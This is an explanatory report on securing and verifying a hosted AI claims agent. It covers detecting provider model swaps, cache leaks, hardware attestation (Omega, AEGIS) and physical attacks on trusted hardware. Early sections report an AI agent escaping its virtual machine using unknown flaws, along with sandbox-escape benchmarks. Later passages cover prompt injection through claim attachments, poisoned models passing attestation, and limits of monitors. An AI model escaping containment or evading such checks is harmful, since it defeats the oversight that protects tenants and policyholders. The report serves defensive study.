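Other tenants on the insurer's infrastructure may be running AI agents too, and an agent with strong hacking skills can search by itself for a way out of its virtual machine. Trail of Bits, a security company, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to read a file on the host from inside a virtual machine. The company's researcher would normally use this set-up to contain such an agent.

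Trail of Bits counts three escapes from the virtual machine, although in the first the agent only froze the host. After the researcher updated the host's kernel, the agent escaped through flaws in a networking library. The researcher then rebuilt the virtual machine's software from the latest source code, and the agent escaped again after about 12 hours of work, using one known flaw and three previously unknown ones.

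The test conditions made the agent's task easier. The researcher started the agent on the host, outside the virtual machine, because failed attempts might crash the virtual machine. The host ran an older version of Linux that lacked some fixes, and the researcher restarted the host after each freeze. On a commercial cloud, an attacker who froze the host would lose the session and probably alert the provider.

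The Firecracker result is more relevant to hosted agents, because Firecracker is a microVM system with few features to attack. The agent did not escape, but Trail of Bits says it might have with more time. One failed attempt by one model is encouraging, but it can't show that a microVM would withstand a later model or a longer attack.

According to SC Media UK, researchers at Accomplish AI exploited a kernel flaw so that an AI agent could break out of Claude Cowork's virtual machine, although the article's headline credits the agent with the escape. The case is therefore better evidence of a weak barrier than of what the agent could have done alone.

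*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a test of whether models can escape from containers. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the test containers were given known kinds of weakness, such as configuration mistakes and kernel flaws, and capable models found and exploited them. Since every container in the test had a planted weakness, the results don't show how many real containers have one. They suggest that a provider should not count on a known weakness going unnoticed.

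### Why customers cannot observe their neighbours

Effective isolation also prevents a tenant from seeing who else is using the machine. From inside a microVM, the insurer can observe only virtual hardware and its own programs. It may notice that the processor has slowed down, but another tenant's heavy use, a usage limit or a failing disk can each cause that. The AWS and Microsoft guides do not identify the other tenants to a customer. If the insurer searched the shared hardware for traces of other tenants, it would be attacking them.

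Ordinary monitoring is unlikely to reveal the flaws in the table either. Each appears only when someone deliberately does something a normal agent has no reason to do, and finding it takes detailed knowledge of the provider's software. Security companies have that knowledge and can spend months on one product. An insurer could hire such a company to test its own sandbox, with the provider's permission, but the testers would still be unable to see the other customers on the host.

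Prompt caches are an exception because providers deliberately show customers the benefit through faster replies and discounts for cached tokens. These help sell the service, but a customer can also use them to check who else can use the cache.

### What 300 clean probes can show

Suppose the insurer runs the four-request test 300 times, each time with new random text and at a random moment, and never sees a leak. If each probe had an independent probability p of revealing one, the probability of 300 clean results would be

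(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the leak rate were 1%, the probability of 300 clean results would be 0.049. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. It cannot rule out a rate of 0.5%, which would still produce 300 clean results 22% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound after n clean probes is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean probes.

When a small test finds no sharing, the true rate may still be high. Sun and colleagues saw no sharing in three trials with separate credentials, but calculated that the true rate could still be as high as 71%, using a slightly stricter method. Fahey found sharing in 4.8% of requests to OpenAI through OpenRouter. At that rate, an auditor who sent 20 probes would have a 37% chance of seeing no sharing, and would need 61 probes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

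The 1% bound also holds only if every leak shows up in the test. If the test detects only half of them, 300 clean probes bound the real rate at about 2%. The probes must also be a fair sample of the service. If the insurer sends all 300 in one evening and they all reach the same server, it learns almost nothing about the other servers. The provider may change its configuration the next day, so a few probes every week are more useful than a single large test.

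This arithmetic doesn't apply to an adversary who leaks selectively. An intruder in the provider's systems might recognise prompts of random letters as a test and keep them separate, while exposing real conversations. No probe would then detect the leak, whether the insurer sent 300 or 300,000. The insurer could make its probes look like real claims, but that wouldn't help if the intruder was interested in only one policyholder.

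Even an intruder who chose sessions at random could easily escape notice. If the intruder copied one session in every 10,000, the chance that 300 probe sessions would include a copied one would be only 3%. Even if one were copied, the insurer would not notice, because copying a session does not change the agent's replies or the cached-token counts.

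## Tests of which model the provider is running

Replacing the model, unlike copying a session, usually changes the agent's replies at least slightly, so the insurer can test for it. Suppose the insurer chose its model after trying it on sample claims. If the provider later substituted a cheaper model, or an intruder altered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the harness would still log the same model name. Replaying the harness would not expose the change either, because the auditor would feed in the recorded replies. Developers describe their models in documents called model cards, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a card provides no cryptographic guarantee about which model is deployed.

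The model a provider runs can change without malicious intent. Many providers save memory and computing time through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits and makes the model slightly less precise. A busy service may send overflow requests to another model. Bugs can also alter a model's output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

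### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers. Models choose their words partly at random, so the sets will differ even if the provider is running the same model. The test checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

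For two answers to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are answers from the trusted copy, q and q′ are answers from the provider, and E is the average over pairs. Suppose two answers from the same source share 12 tokens on average. If answers from different sources also share 12, the MMD is 0. If they share only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To judge whether 6 is large, the auditor can repeatedly split all the answers at random into two piles and count how often the MMD between the piles is at least 6.

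The test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, using 25 prompts with about ten answers to each, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Its power was much lower against fp16, a mild reduction in precision.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one model offered by one provider. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be quantisation, a bug or an undisclosed setting. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model, did.

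### Which substitutions the tests missed

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several tests against providers that might be hiding a substitution.

| Test | What it can catch | What it missed or cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on each model's writing style | A different model, with about 98% accuracy in earlier work | Quantised models, where accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing |
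| Asking the model what it is | The wrong model family, if nobody has told the model to lie | Size and quantisation; a hidden instruction can also change the answer |
| Model equality testing | Quantisation of some larger models | Quantisation of smaller models; a swap affecting 20% of requests |
| Benchmark scores | A clearly weaker model | Quantisation; a provider that recognises the questions and uses the right model for them |
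| Comparing the probabilities the model gave to each token | Even small changes to the weights | Closed models, and providers that do not report probabilities |

Model equality testing fails to detect occasional swapping because most of the answers still come from the advertised model. When 20% came from the quantised model, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to customers could reliably catch a determined provider, and suggested hardware attestation as an alternative.

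Later tests have done better, although they also show how much honest providers vary. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses a trusted copy of the model to score how unlikely each reply is. It adjusts for any shift that affects all the replies, such as a different randomness setting, then counts the replies that still look odd. It wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. When a substitute model wrote 10% of 200 replies, the test detected the main substitutes in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the model and the type of request. In the settings where the researchers also tried model equality testing under these conditions, it detected none of them. Results could also depend on who served the substitute. With ordinary user requests and a 10% swap, API-TAIL detected an older Qwen model in 69% of audits when one company served it, but in almost none when the replies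 came from the developer's own platform.

A customer of a closed model has no trusted copy to run, but may be able to use the developer's own service as a reference. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a test that asks each service for random numbers or strings and compares the answers, which follow different patterns in different models. When 30% of requests went to another model, IRIS detected this in 85% of audits on average, with false alarms in 1.7%. The 85% average covers only pairs of models that IRIS could tell apart well enough. IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which the researchers attribute to real differences in quantisation and computing routines. An insurer that found such a difference would therefore have good reason to question its provider, but would need more evidence before accusing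 it of fraud.

Watching for changes over time is cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested one token an hour from each of 189 endpoints for more than four months and recorded its probability. It found 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers. The method costs about 14 cents a year in tokens, compared with $146 for model equality testing. Tracking can show that the model probably changed on a certain day, but not whether it was the right model before that.

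### Resold access

The risk is greater when a customer buys access from a reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which sell indirect access to well-known models without documenting where they send requests. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, then tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity check. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

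The researchers measured the checks' error rates by setting up six endpoints and choosing the model behind each. The identity check wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints running the claimed model and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. The failed identity checks are therefore unlikely to be mostly false alarms, although three services cannot represent the whole market.

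*KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the official service by asking questions near the limit of the model's knowledge. It detected all 155 model substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and flagged none of the 16 comparisons without a substitution. An insurer would probably not buy from a shadow API, but the software company that supplies its claims agent might, so the insurer should ask for the full route from the agent to the model and test it.

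### Checking part of the computation again

If the agent uses an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), an auditor can check the provider's computation by running the model over a saved reply. This is faster than generating the reply, because the model can process a finished text in one pass but has to write a new one token by token.

These tests are difficult because machines running the same model can give different outputs for the same prompt, even when the provider is honest. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order depends on the graphics chip, the software and the number of other requests that the server is processing. A tiny difference in the total can change one token and then everything after it. Karvonen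 and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice turned off, and produced 80 different replies.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal state and allows for small differences. For every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, because rounding affects these least, and packs them into 258 bytes. The auditor recomputes the values and allows up to 38 of the 128 to differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. Honest runs on different chips and software differed in at most 28 exponents. Runs with an altered prompt differed in at least 67, and runs with a different model in at least 125.

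TOPLOC produced no false positives or false negatives in these tests. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it added 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider, and each check took 81 milliseconds. TOPLOC may miss quantisation to eight bits, because the difference this causes is close to normal variation.

A more serious gap is that the saved values show that the correct model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. An intruder could write a false letter with another model, run the correct model over it and save the resulting values.

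Token-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, closes most of this gap by also checking how the provider chose each token. The provider has to reveal its sampling procedure and use an agreed random seed, a number that fixes all the "random" choices. The model gives every possible token a score ℓ, the seed adds noise g, and the provider should choose the token with the highest total. For each token t* in the reply, the auditor computes

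δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

where t̂ is the token the auditor's own copy would have chosen and T is the setting that controls randomness. If the tokens match, δ is zero. More than 98% match when the provider is honest, and rounding usually causes only small gaps in the rest. The auditor averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on different machines.

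This method separated four-bit quantisation from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while detecting a subtler change typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, it could not distinguish the smallest changes from normal differences between chips. A second method, Activation-DiFR, requires the provider to send a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal state, often less than one byte per token. It needed only two tokens to detect four-bit quantisation, but like TOPLOC it cannot identify which model generated the text.

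A customer can use Token-DiFR without a shared seed by turning randomness off, but a dishonest provider could then run the correct model for those requests and a different one for the rest. All of these methods require the auditor to have the model's weights, so for a closed model such as Claude, only Anthropic or someone it trusts with the weights could do the check.

Engineers are also trying to remove the variation. *LLM-42* (2026) rechecks tokens as the server produces them and rolls back when they don't match. *Vosti* (2026) restricts the server to computing routines that give bit-for-bit identical results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) achieved identical results for one major part of the computation on three generations of chips. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces a graphics chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. If a provider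 adopted such a system, an auditor could demand an exact match instead of deciding how much difference to tolerate.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof could let the insurer check a closed model without seeing its weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The provider then sends a proof with each reply that a model with those weights produced the reply.

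Cryptographic proofs of inference are still far too slow for everyday use. One system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a single computation by a model with seven billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *zkComposer* (2026) found that adding processor threads beyond 16 did not speed up another system. None of the four vendors that *Beyond Training* (2026) examined offers such proofs.

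Proving only part of the computation takes less work. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided a run of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, into 163 pieces. The provider commits to the results of every piece before it learns which pieces it must prove. In their test, proving the first piece, the last piece and three random ones took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds.

If exactly one of the other 161 pieces were false, the chance of catching it would be 3/161, or 1.9%. An auditor would need 160 independent checks of the same fault for a 95% chance. The proof also covers a version of the model with simplified arithmetic, which may behave differently from the ordinary one. Lim and Yong compared two such versions of TinyLlama, a much smaller model, and found that the versions agreed on the most likely next token about 85% of the time. The commitment fixes a set of weights,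 so someone still has to confirm that those weights belong to the model the insurer ordered.

### Detecting a swap that affects 1% of requests

Suppose the provider randomly sends one request in a hundred to a cheaper model. By the same arithmetic as for the cache probes, 299 queries give a 95% chance that at least one went to the cheaper model. That many queries would be enough if a check could recognise every swapped reply and never raise a false alarm.

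A test based only on text is less reliable. Suppose it flags half of the swapped replies and 1% of the honest ones. An honest provider would then have 1% of its replies flagged, and the swapping provider would have

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% = 1.49%

The insurer needs about 5,500 queries to tell these rates apart with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a swap. It would expect about 55 flagged replies from an honest provider and 82 from the one swapping models, and could raise an alarm at 68.

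*API-TAIL* puts the charge for 200 requests to open models at under 16 cents, so 5,500 would cost less than five dollars, although a leading closed model would cost more. It would be harder to know how often the test flags an honest provider's replies. If an honest provider's settings caused the test to flag 1.5% of replies instead of 1%, the insurer would wrongly accuse it, and more queries would only make the insurer more confident in its mistake. The published API-TAIL tests include no swaps below 5%, so they don't show that the method works at 1%.

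For an open-weight model, the insurer would do better to recheck about 300 randomly chosen replies with fingerprints of the model's internal state, and examine any suspicious ones again. It should choose the 300 from replies to real claims after the provider has answered, so that the provider cannot recognise the test. The calculation assumes that swaps of the model are random. A random sample would probably miss an intruder who altered the model for only one policyholder, so the insurer should also check any reply that someone disputes.

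### What a correct model leaves open

Even if the insurer confirms that the right model answered every request in March, the model could have written a wrong summary because long-term memory held a false note, or obeyed an instruction planted in a claim attachment. The harness could have sent a different letter from the one the model wrote, or run a policy lookup the model never requested. An administrator could have copied every policy record while the model was reading it, and every test of the model would still have passed.

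## Hardware attestation of agent runtimes

In a confidential virtual machine, an administrator who copied the agent's memory through the hypervisor would get only ciphertext. But before the insurer hands over any records, it needs evidence that its agent is running in such a machine, with the right software. Remote attestation provides this evidence as a signed statement from the hardware about the software a remote machine loaded.

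*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes how enclaves separate three roles: a cloud provider runs the chip, a processor maker such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. The customer no longer has to trust the provider to keep the data confidential, but does have to trust the processor maker.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, it includes AMD's firmware and the software inside the virtual machine, but excludes the hypervisor, the device drivers and the cloud's management software (Powell, 2022, *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*). AMD assumes that the provider may run a malicious hypervisor, attach malicious devices or start the machine from an altered image. AMD trusts the provider only to keep the machine running.

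### From loading to the release of secrets

Suppose the insurer runs the claims agent in a confidential virtual machine. The provider handles the machine's image before it starts, so the image must not contain any secrets. The insurer sends those last:

1. The provider's hypervisor loads the image into memory one page at a time. A security processor on the chip keeps a running hash of what it receives, LD := H(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata), where the metadata includes the type of page. The final value of LD is the *measurement*. If the provider had altered a single byte of the image, the measurement would be different.
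2. The insurer sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. Software inside the machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and asks the security processor for a report containing that hash. The request passes through the hypervisor, which can block it but cannot read or change it.
4. The security processor adds the measurement, the firmware versions and the machine's settings, and signs the report.
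5. The insurer checks the signature against AMD's certificates, recomputes the hash from its own nonce, and compares the measurement with a *reference value*, which it calculated in advance from the image it meant to run.
6. If everything matches, the insurer encrypts the credential for its policy database with the public key and sends it. Only the machine that holds the private key can decrypt it.

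If any check fails, the insurer withholds the credential and the agent cannot read any policies. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) gives the standard names for these roles. The machine is the attester, whoever checks the report is the verifier, and whoever acts on the result is the relying party. Here the insurer is both verifier and relying party. If it let the provider verify the reports, it would again be trusting the provider's own claims.

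The nonce lets the verifier determine that the machine produced the report for the current check, as IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) explains. Otherwise, the provider could start an altered image and send a genuine report from last month. Without the hash of the public key, the provider could forward a genuine report from a machine running the unaltered image but have the insurer send its secrets to a different machine.

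The insurer also has to check the firmware versions and settings. AMD derives the signing key from a secret in the chip combined with the firmware version, so a chip running old firmware cannot produce a valid signature for a newer version. The settings show whether the host may use debugging commands, which could let it read the protected memory.

Attestation protocols can have flaws. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) proved secrecy and authentication properties of AMD's interface, but found attacks on the integrity of attestation reports. A separate weakness let a cloud provider deceive a third party about whether a virtual machine was running on a secure platform.

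### Later software and graphics chips

The initial measurement often covers only part of the software. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes a product in which it covers the operating system's kernel, start-up files and start-up options. An agent's harness, tool definitions and standing instructions might load later.

Layered attestation extends the check to this later software. Each stage measures the next one before starting it, so the firmware might measure the kernel, which measures the harness, which measures its tool definitions. If the harness downloaded a plug-in that no stage measured, the report would not show it. The insurer therefore has to ask which files the measurements cover.

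Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), whose memory the host can normally read. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode that prevents this. Before using the GPU, the virtual machine requests a signed report of the GPU's identity, firmware version and confidential-computing capabilities. The two then set up an encrypted channel, and the GPU rejects any request sent outside that channel, including those from the host. The virtual machine can include a hash of the GPU's report in its own report, so the customer can check that the two reports belong together.

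Forough and colleagues report that confidential GPUs processed 4% to 8% less text per second in benchmarks, and that the loss shrank when the GPU handled more requests at once. Most benchmarks used models with up to 70 billion parameters, and nobody has thoroughly measured the slowdown when many agents share a GPU.

If the claims agent uses another company's model service, the transcript leaves the protected machine, and the insurer would have to attest that service separately.

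### Omega's design

Bodea and colleagues built Omega, a system that protects agents, their model and their records together. Confidential virtual machines took 18.12 seconds each to start, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 on a host, which makes it hard to give every agent its own. In the researchers' simulation of 10,000 agents handling a million prompts on 64 servers, 1% of requests waited more than 38 seconds for a place to run when each agent had a separate confidential machine, 22.5 times as long as with containers.

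Omega instead puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and divides it with privilege levels, which are a feature of AMD's processors.

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the most privileged | A small trusted monitor | Sets the other levels' access to memory and protects the measurements |
| 1 | The agent platform and orchestrator | Starts agents, reaches the GPU, disk and network, enforces rules and writes the log |
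| 2 | Agents and the model service | Work in their own memory and ask level 1 for everything else |

In this design, the processor stops an agent at level 2 from changing the rules or the log at level 1. But all agents share level 2, so software at level 1 has to keep them apart. If the insurer ran one agent per policyholder, a flaw in that software could expose one policyholder's conversation to another's agent.

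Omega's *differential attestation* avoids repeating the same checks for every request. The user checks the platform and GPU once, with a nonce, and agrees on a key for later messages. Omega measures the model, the agent's code and the agent's rules when it first loads them, and stores the measurements. For each request, it measures only the input, the user's rules and the output, then combines these measurements with the stored ones in a new report.

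Omega took 8.3 seconds to measure the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent, and 0.2 for the input and output. Repeating every measurement would add almost 26 seconds to each request, but reusing earlier results reduces the added time to about 0.2 seconds.

For the burst-pipe claim, attestation would give the insurer and its auditor evidence of which model and agent code produced the reply to the policyholder. If the provider replaced the model for even one request in a hundred, the report for that request would show a different measurement, whereas the statistical tests might need thousands of queries to detect the change.

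Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to check the protocol. They showed that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works and that the connection to the store of agents and models is secure.

Omega also checks every tool call, and every message to another agent, against rules that the agent cannot change. A rule can restrict the destination, the function, its inputs and the number of calls, or require a person's approval. The insurer could write this one for policy lookups:

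allow :- functionIs("policy_lookup") ∧ eq(argVal("policy_number"), 4471)

Omega lets an agent's developer leave blanks in a rule for the user to fill in with each request. The insurer's app could insert the logged-in policyholder's number. If planted text then told the agent to look up a neighbour's policy, Omega would block the call.

The log records each agent's start and end, its tasks, its model and tool calls, the decisions on whether to allow them, and its results. It is tamper-evident, and attestation adds evidence about which software wrote it. Omega returns the relevant entries with each result, so the insurer gets its copy immediately. Omega also protects the agent's long-term memory against rollback. It encrypts each entry and numbers it from a trusted counter, so it would detect if the provider restored Monday's backup on Wednesday, although the provider could still delete the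 whole store.

### What the tests of Omega showed

The table compares Omega with three ways of giving each agent its own environment. The containers and ordinary virtual machines used a GPU without confidential mode.

| | Containers | Ordinary virtual machines | Confidential virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an agent | Omega took 3.3 times as long | Omega was 65 times faster | Omega was 181 times faster |
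| Average time per turn of the agent's loop | 36% longer | 7% longer | 5% to 20% shorter |
| Memory for many idle agents | 1.54 GiB more | 5.7 times less | 10.6 times less |
| Time until the model's first token | 31.3 ms, against 20.4 | 31.3 ms, against 22.7 | 31.3 ms, against 31.8 |

An agent in Omega started in about a tenth of a second. According to the paper's introduction, Omega matches the performance of systems without confidential hardware. This is fair for the model's output rate, which differed by less than 3% from the rate in ordinary virtual machines, but not for agents that took 36% longer per turn than in containers.

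A more important limitation is that the prototype ran these tests without its privilege levels or its measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues timed a switch between levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and estimated that switching would add no more than 0.03% to a task's running time. The estimate is plausible, but the tests provide no evidence that the barriers between levels would withstand an attack.

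The rules did run during the security tests. Planted instructions succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without the rules, depending on the attack, and in none with them, although the defence against one type of attack relied on the user refusing to confirm an altered payment. The researchers wrote rules for the attacks they were testing and used imitation tools, so the results show that Omega enforces suitable rules, but not that a deployer would think of them.

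Even when Omega blocked an attack, the agent did not always finish its work. One model made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts under normal conditions. That fell to 71.2% when an attacker had planted instructions, and Omega's rules raised it only to 81%. An insurer using such an agent to process claims would need a person to handle the ones that stalled.

Omega's threat model excludes three kinds of attack:

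- *Physical attacks*, in which someone tampers with the server itself.
- *Side-channel attacks*, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or patterns of memory access.
- *Denial of service.* The provider can still slow the agent down or switch it off.

It also assumes that a component keeps behaving as measured after Omega checks it, and offers no defence if an attacker compromises that component later.

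### Attested services already in use

Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% reported using confidential computing in production and another 57% reported testing it. These figures cover all kinds of software, and services designed for attested AI are newer.

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the servers' software images for researchers to inspect and lists each image's measurements in a public, append-only log. A customer's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements appear in that log. Google launched Private AI Compute in 2025 for similar purposes. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips and also uses attestation before a device sends data.

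Apple and Google each design the hardware, write the software and operate the service, so neither has Schneier's separation between the company that runs the chip and the company that secures it. Apple partly makes up for this by letting outsiders inspect the software and by making it harder to secretly give one customer a different version. But someone who distrusts Apple as a hardware maker gains little from a statement signed by Apple's hardware.

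The insurer can't run its claims agent on either service, because both support the companies' own AI features. It would more likely use a general toolkit, such as the one Edgeless Systems sells or Phala Network's dstack, which puts ordinary containers into confidential virtual machines on Intel processors. With these toolkits, the insurer has to manage its own reference values, whereas Apple and Google manage them for their users.

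### What a matching measurement leaves open

A measurement identifies the code as it was when the machine loaded it. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the harness and takes over the running program, the launch measurement stays the same. The insurer could ask for a new report with a new nonce, but that report would still contain the measurement from launch.

The agent can also do harm without any change to its code, for example by following instructions planted in a claim attachment. Forough and colleagues write that protected hardware "will faithfully execute that flawed behavior".

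Someone also has to inspect the measured code. A matching hash shows only that the machine runs the version the insurer approved, and that version could itself contain a backdoor. Inspection is easier when the developer publishes the source code and the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical image. Inspecting a model is much harder, because nobody can read billions of weights and rule out hidden behaviour. Forough and colleagues note that a model poisoned during training would pass attestation.

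Each software update produces a new measurement. The insurer can inspect every release before approving its reference value, but this delays security fixes. If it instead accepts any release the developer has signed, an attacker who steals the signing key can get malicious code approved. An insurer with a small technical team would probably have to rely on the developer's signature and an outside reviewer.

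Forough and colleagues compared seven research systems, including Omega. None fully protected against stale or replayed attestation evidence, or against side channels. Only one, for Arm processors, fully protected memory confidentiality. Most of the research evidence came from protecting single model calls, which involve neither long-term memory nor a chain of tools.

If an insurer's claims agent delegates work to a repair company's agent, which then calls a pricing tool, the insurer may verify the first machine without knowing who verified the others. No established method combines the machines' attestation reports into one that also shows whether each step stayed within the original instructions. Auditors also lack a standard list of the attestation evidence that a regulated company should keep.

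### Attesting behaviour with AEGIS

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to close the gap between verifying the code an agent loads and verifying what the agent does later. Their system, AEGIS (not the Aegis that Nian and colleagues built to intercept tool calls), protects agents on scientific computing clusters. Each agent has a profile listing the files its task allows it to open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and the amount of data it may send.

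A monitor in the kernel watches the agent's system calls. Every second, it signs a bundle of evidence containing the agent's file accesses, its data volumes and a hash of its process state. A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS can slow the agent, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or terminate it and revoke its credentials. AEGIS also looks for connections between agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads.

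AEGIS detected all four types of attack the researchers staged, in all three trials of each. Detection took about half a second because the attacks began halfway through a one-second interval. By then, the agent had sent between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. 519 bytes is a small part of a scientific dataset, but it could hold a policyholder's name, address and bank details.

The monitor raised no alarm during 42 harmless actions. Even if those actions were a fair sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. In a separate test with four types of scripted attack, AEGIS caught three without its list of known malicious text patterns but needed the list to catch the fourth. The profile is another weak point, because any harmful action it permits counts as normal.

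AEGIS works only if the kernel, monitor and job scheduler have not been tampered with, and the cluster's operator controls all three. If the insurer's agent were subverted on a sound platform, AEGIS would help the insurer, but its signatures would be weak evidence if an intruder controlled the platform.

A deployer could combine the two approaches by running a monitor like AEGIS inside a confidential virtual machine, at a privilege level the agent cannot reach. Ordinary attestation would then identify the monitor, which would report on the agent. Omega's orchestrator already does something similar for tool calls, but it does not inspect what a script does inside the agent's environment. Neither paper tests the full combination.

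### Memory hidden from the provider's monitoring

A provider that cannot read the agent's memory cannot scan it for signs of an attack, because a scanner in the hypervisor would read only ciphertext. For example, Google's threat detection needs information about the programs an agent starts and the scripts it executes, and a confidential virtual machine could hide that information from the host.

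The provider could run its monitor inside the protected machine. The insurer would then have to include the monitor in the measured image, making it part of the trusted computing base. A monitor that can inspect every script and file may also be able to read the policy records. If the provider could update the monitor without the insurer's approval, it would regain much of the access that the hardware was supposed to remove.

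Some monitoring from outside would still work. Forough and colleagues list what an operator may be able to observe without reading the contents: when an agent delegates work, which tools it calls, how often it queries its memory and how much data it transfers. A provider might notice a claims agent suddenly sending gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, but would probably miss one policy record leaked in an otherwise ordinary letter. A curious administrator could also use the same observations to learn something about the insurer's business.

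Confidential machines protect hostile tenants in the same way. Another customer could use one to prepare an attack on the shared hardware, and the provider could not see inside.

The right choice depends on whether the provider is more likely to be compromised, which favors hiding the memory, or the agent is more likely to be subverted, which favors letting more people watch. The insurer can hide the memory and still have the agent watched only if it does the monitoring itself, by running a monitor it has chosen inside the machine and sending the alerts to its own systems. If nobody at the insurer would read those alerts, the insurer could be less likely to discover planted instructions on a confidential machine than on an ordinary machine that the provider monitors.

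### When the provider can open the server

Attestation is less reliable when the suspect has physical access to the hardware. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device for less than €50 that let them extract protected data from servers with Intel and AMD processors. Using it required limited access to the server's motherboard, which maintenance staff might have, and one of the universities says the attack would leave no trace.

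*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of attack to newer servers, using equipment that cost under $1,000. The earlier attacks worked only with an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. On an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date, the researchers extracted a key that let them forge attestation reports and present unprotected software as if it were running in a confidential virtual machine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work without protection. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered secret keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine.

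A forged report is more damaging than a leak from one server, because an attacker who had extracted a key from any suitable machine could use it to sign a report for another machine. The report would pass the insurer's check of the nonce, measurement and signature, and the insurer would send its database credential to the attacker.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption on current processors through an update.

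The makers' position is reasonable for a data centre with a trustworthy operator, whose guards and locks keep attackers away from the machines. But an insurer that suspects the provider cannot assume this, because the provider employs the guards. Attestation still helps this insurer against an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor remotely, or an administrator who has a password but no access to the building. It protects much less against a technician who services the servers or a provider that cooperates with an attacker.

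Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some services are adopting. One verifies that the processor is in a secure data centre, and the other accepts reports only from individual processors known to be in one. Both would make it harder for an outsider to use a forged report from a machine at home. But proof that the server is in the provider's data centre gives little assurance if the suspect works at the provider.

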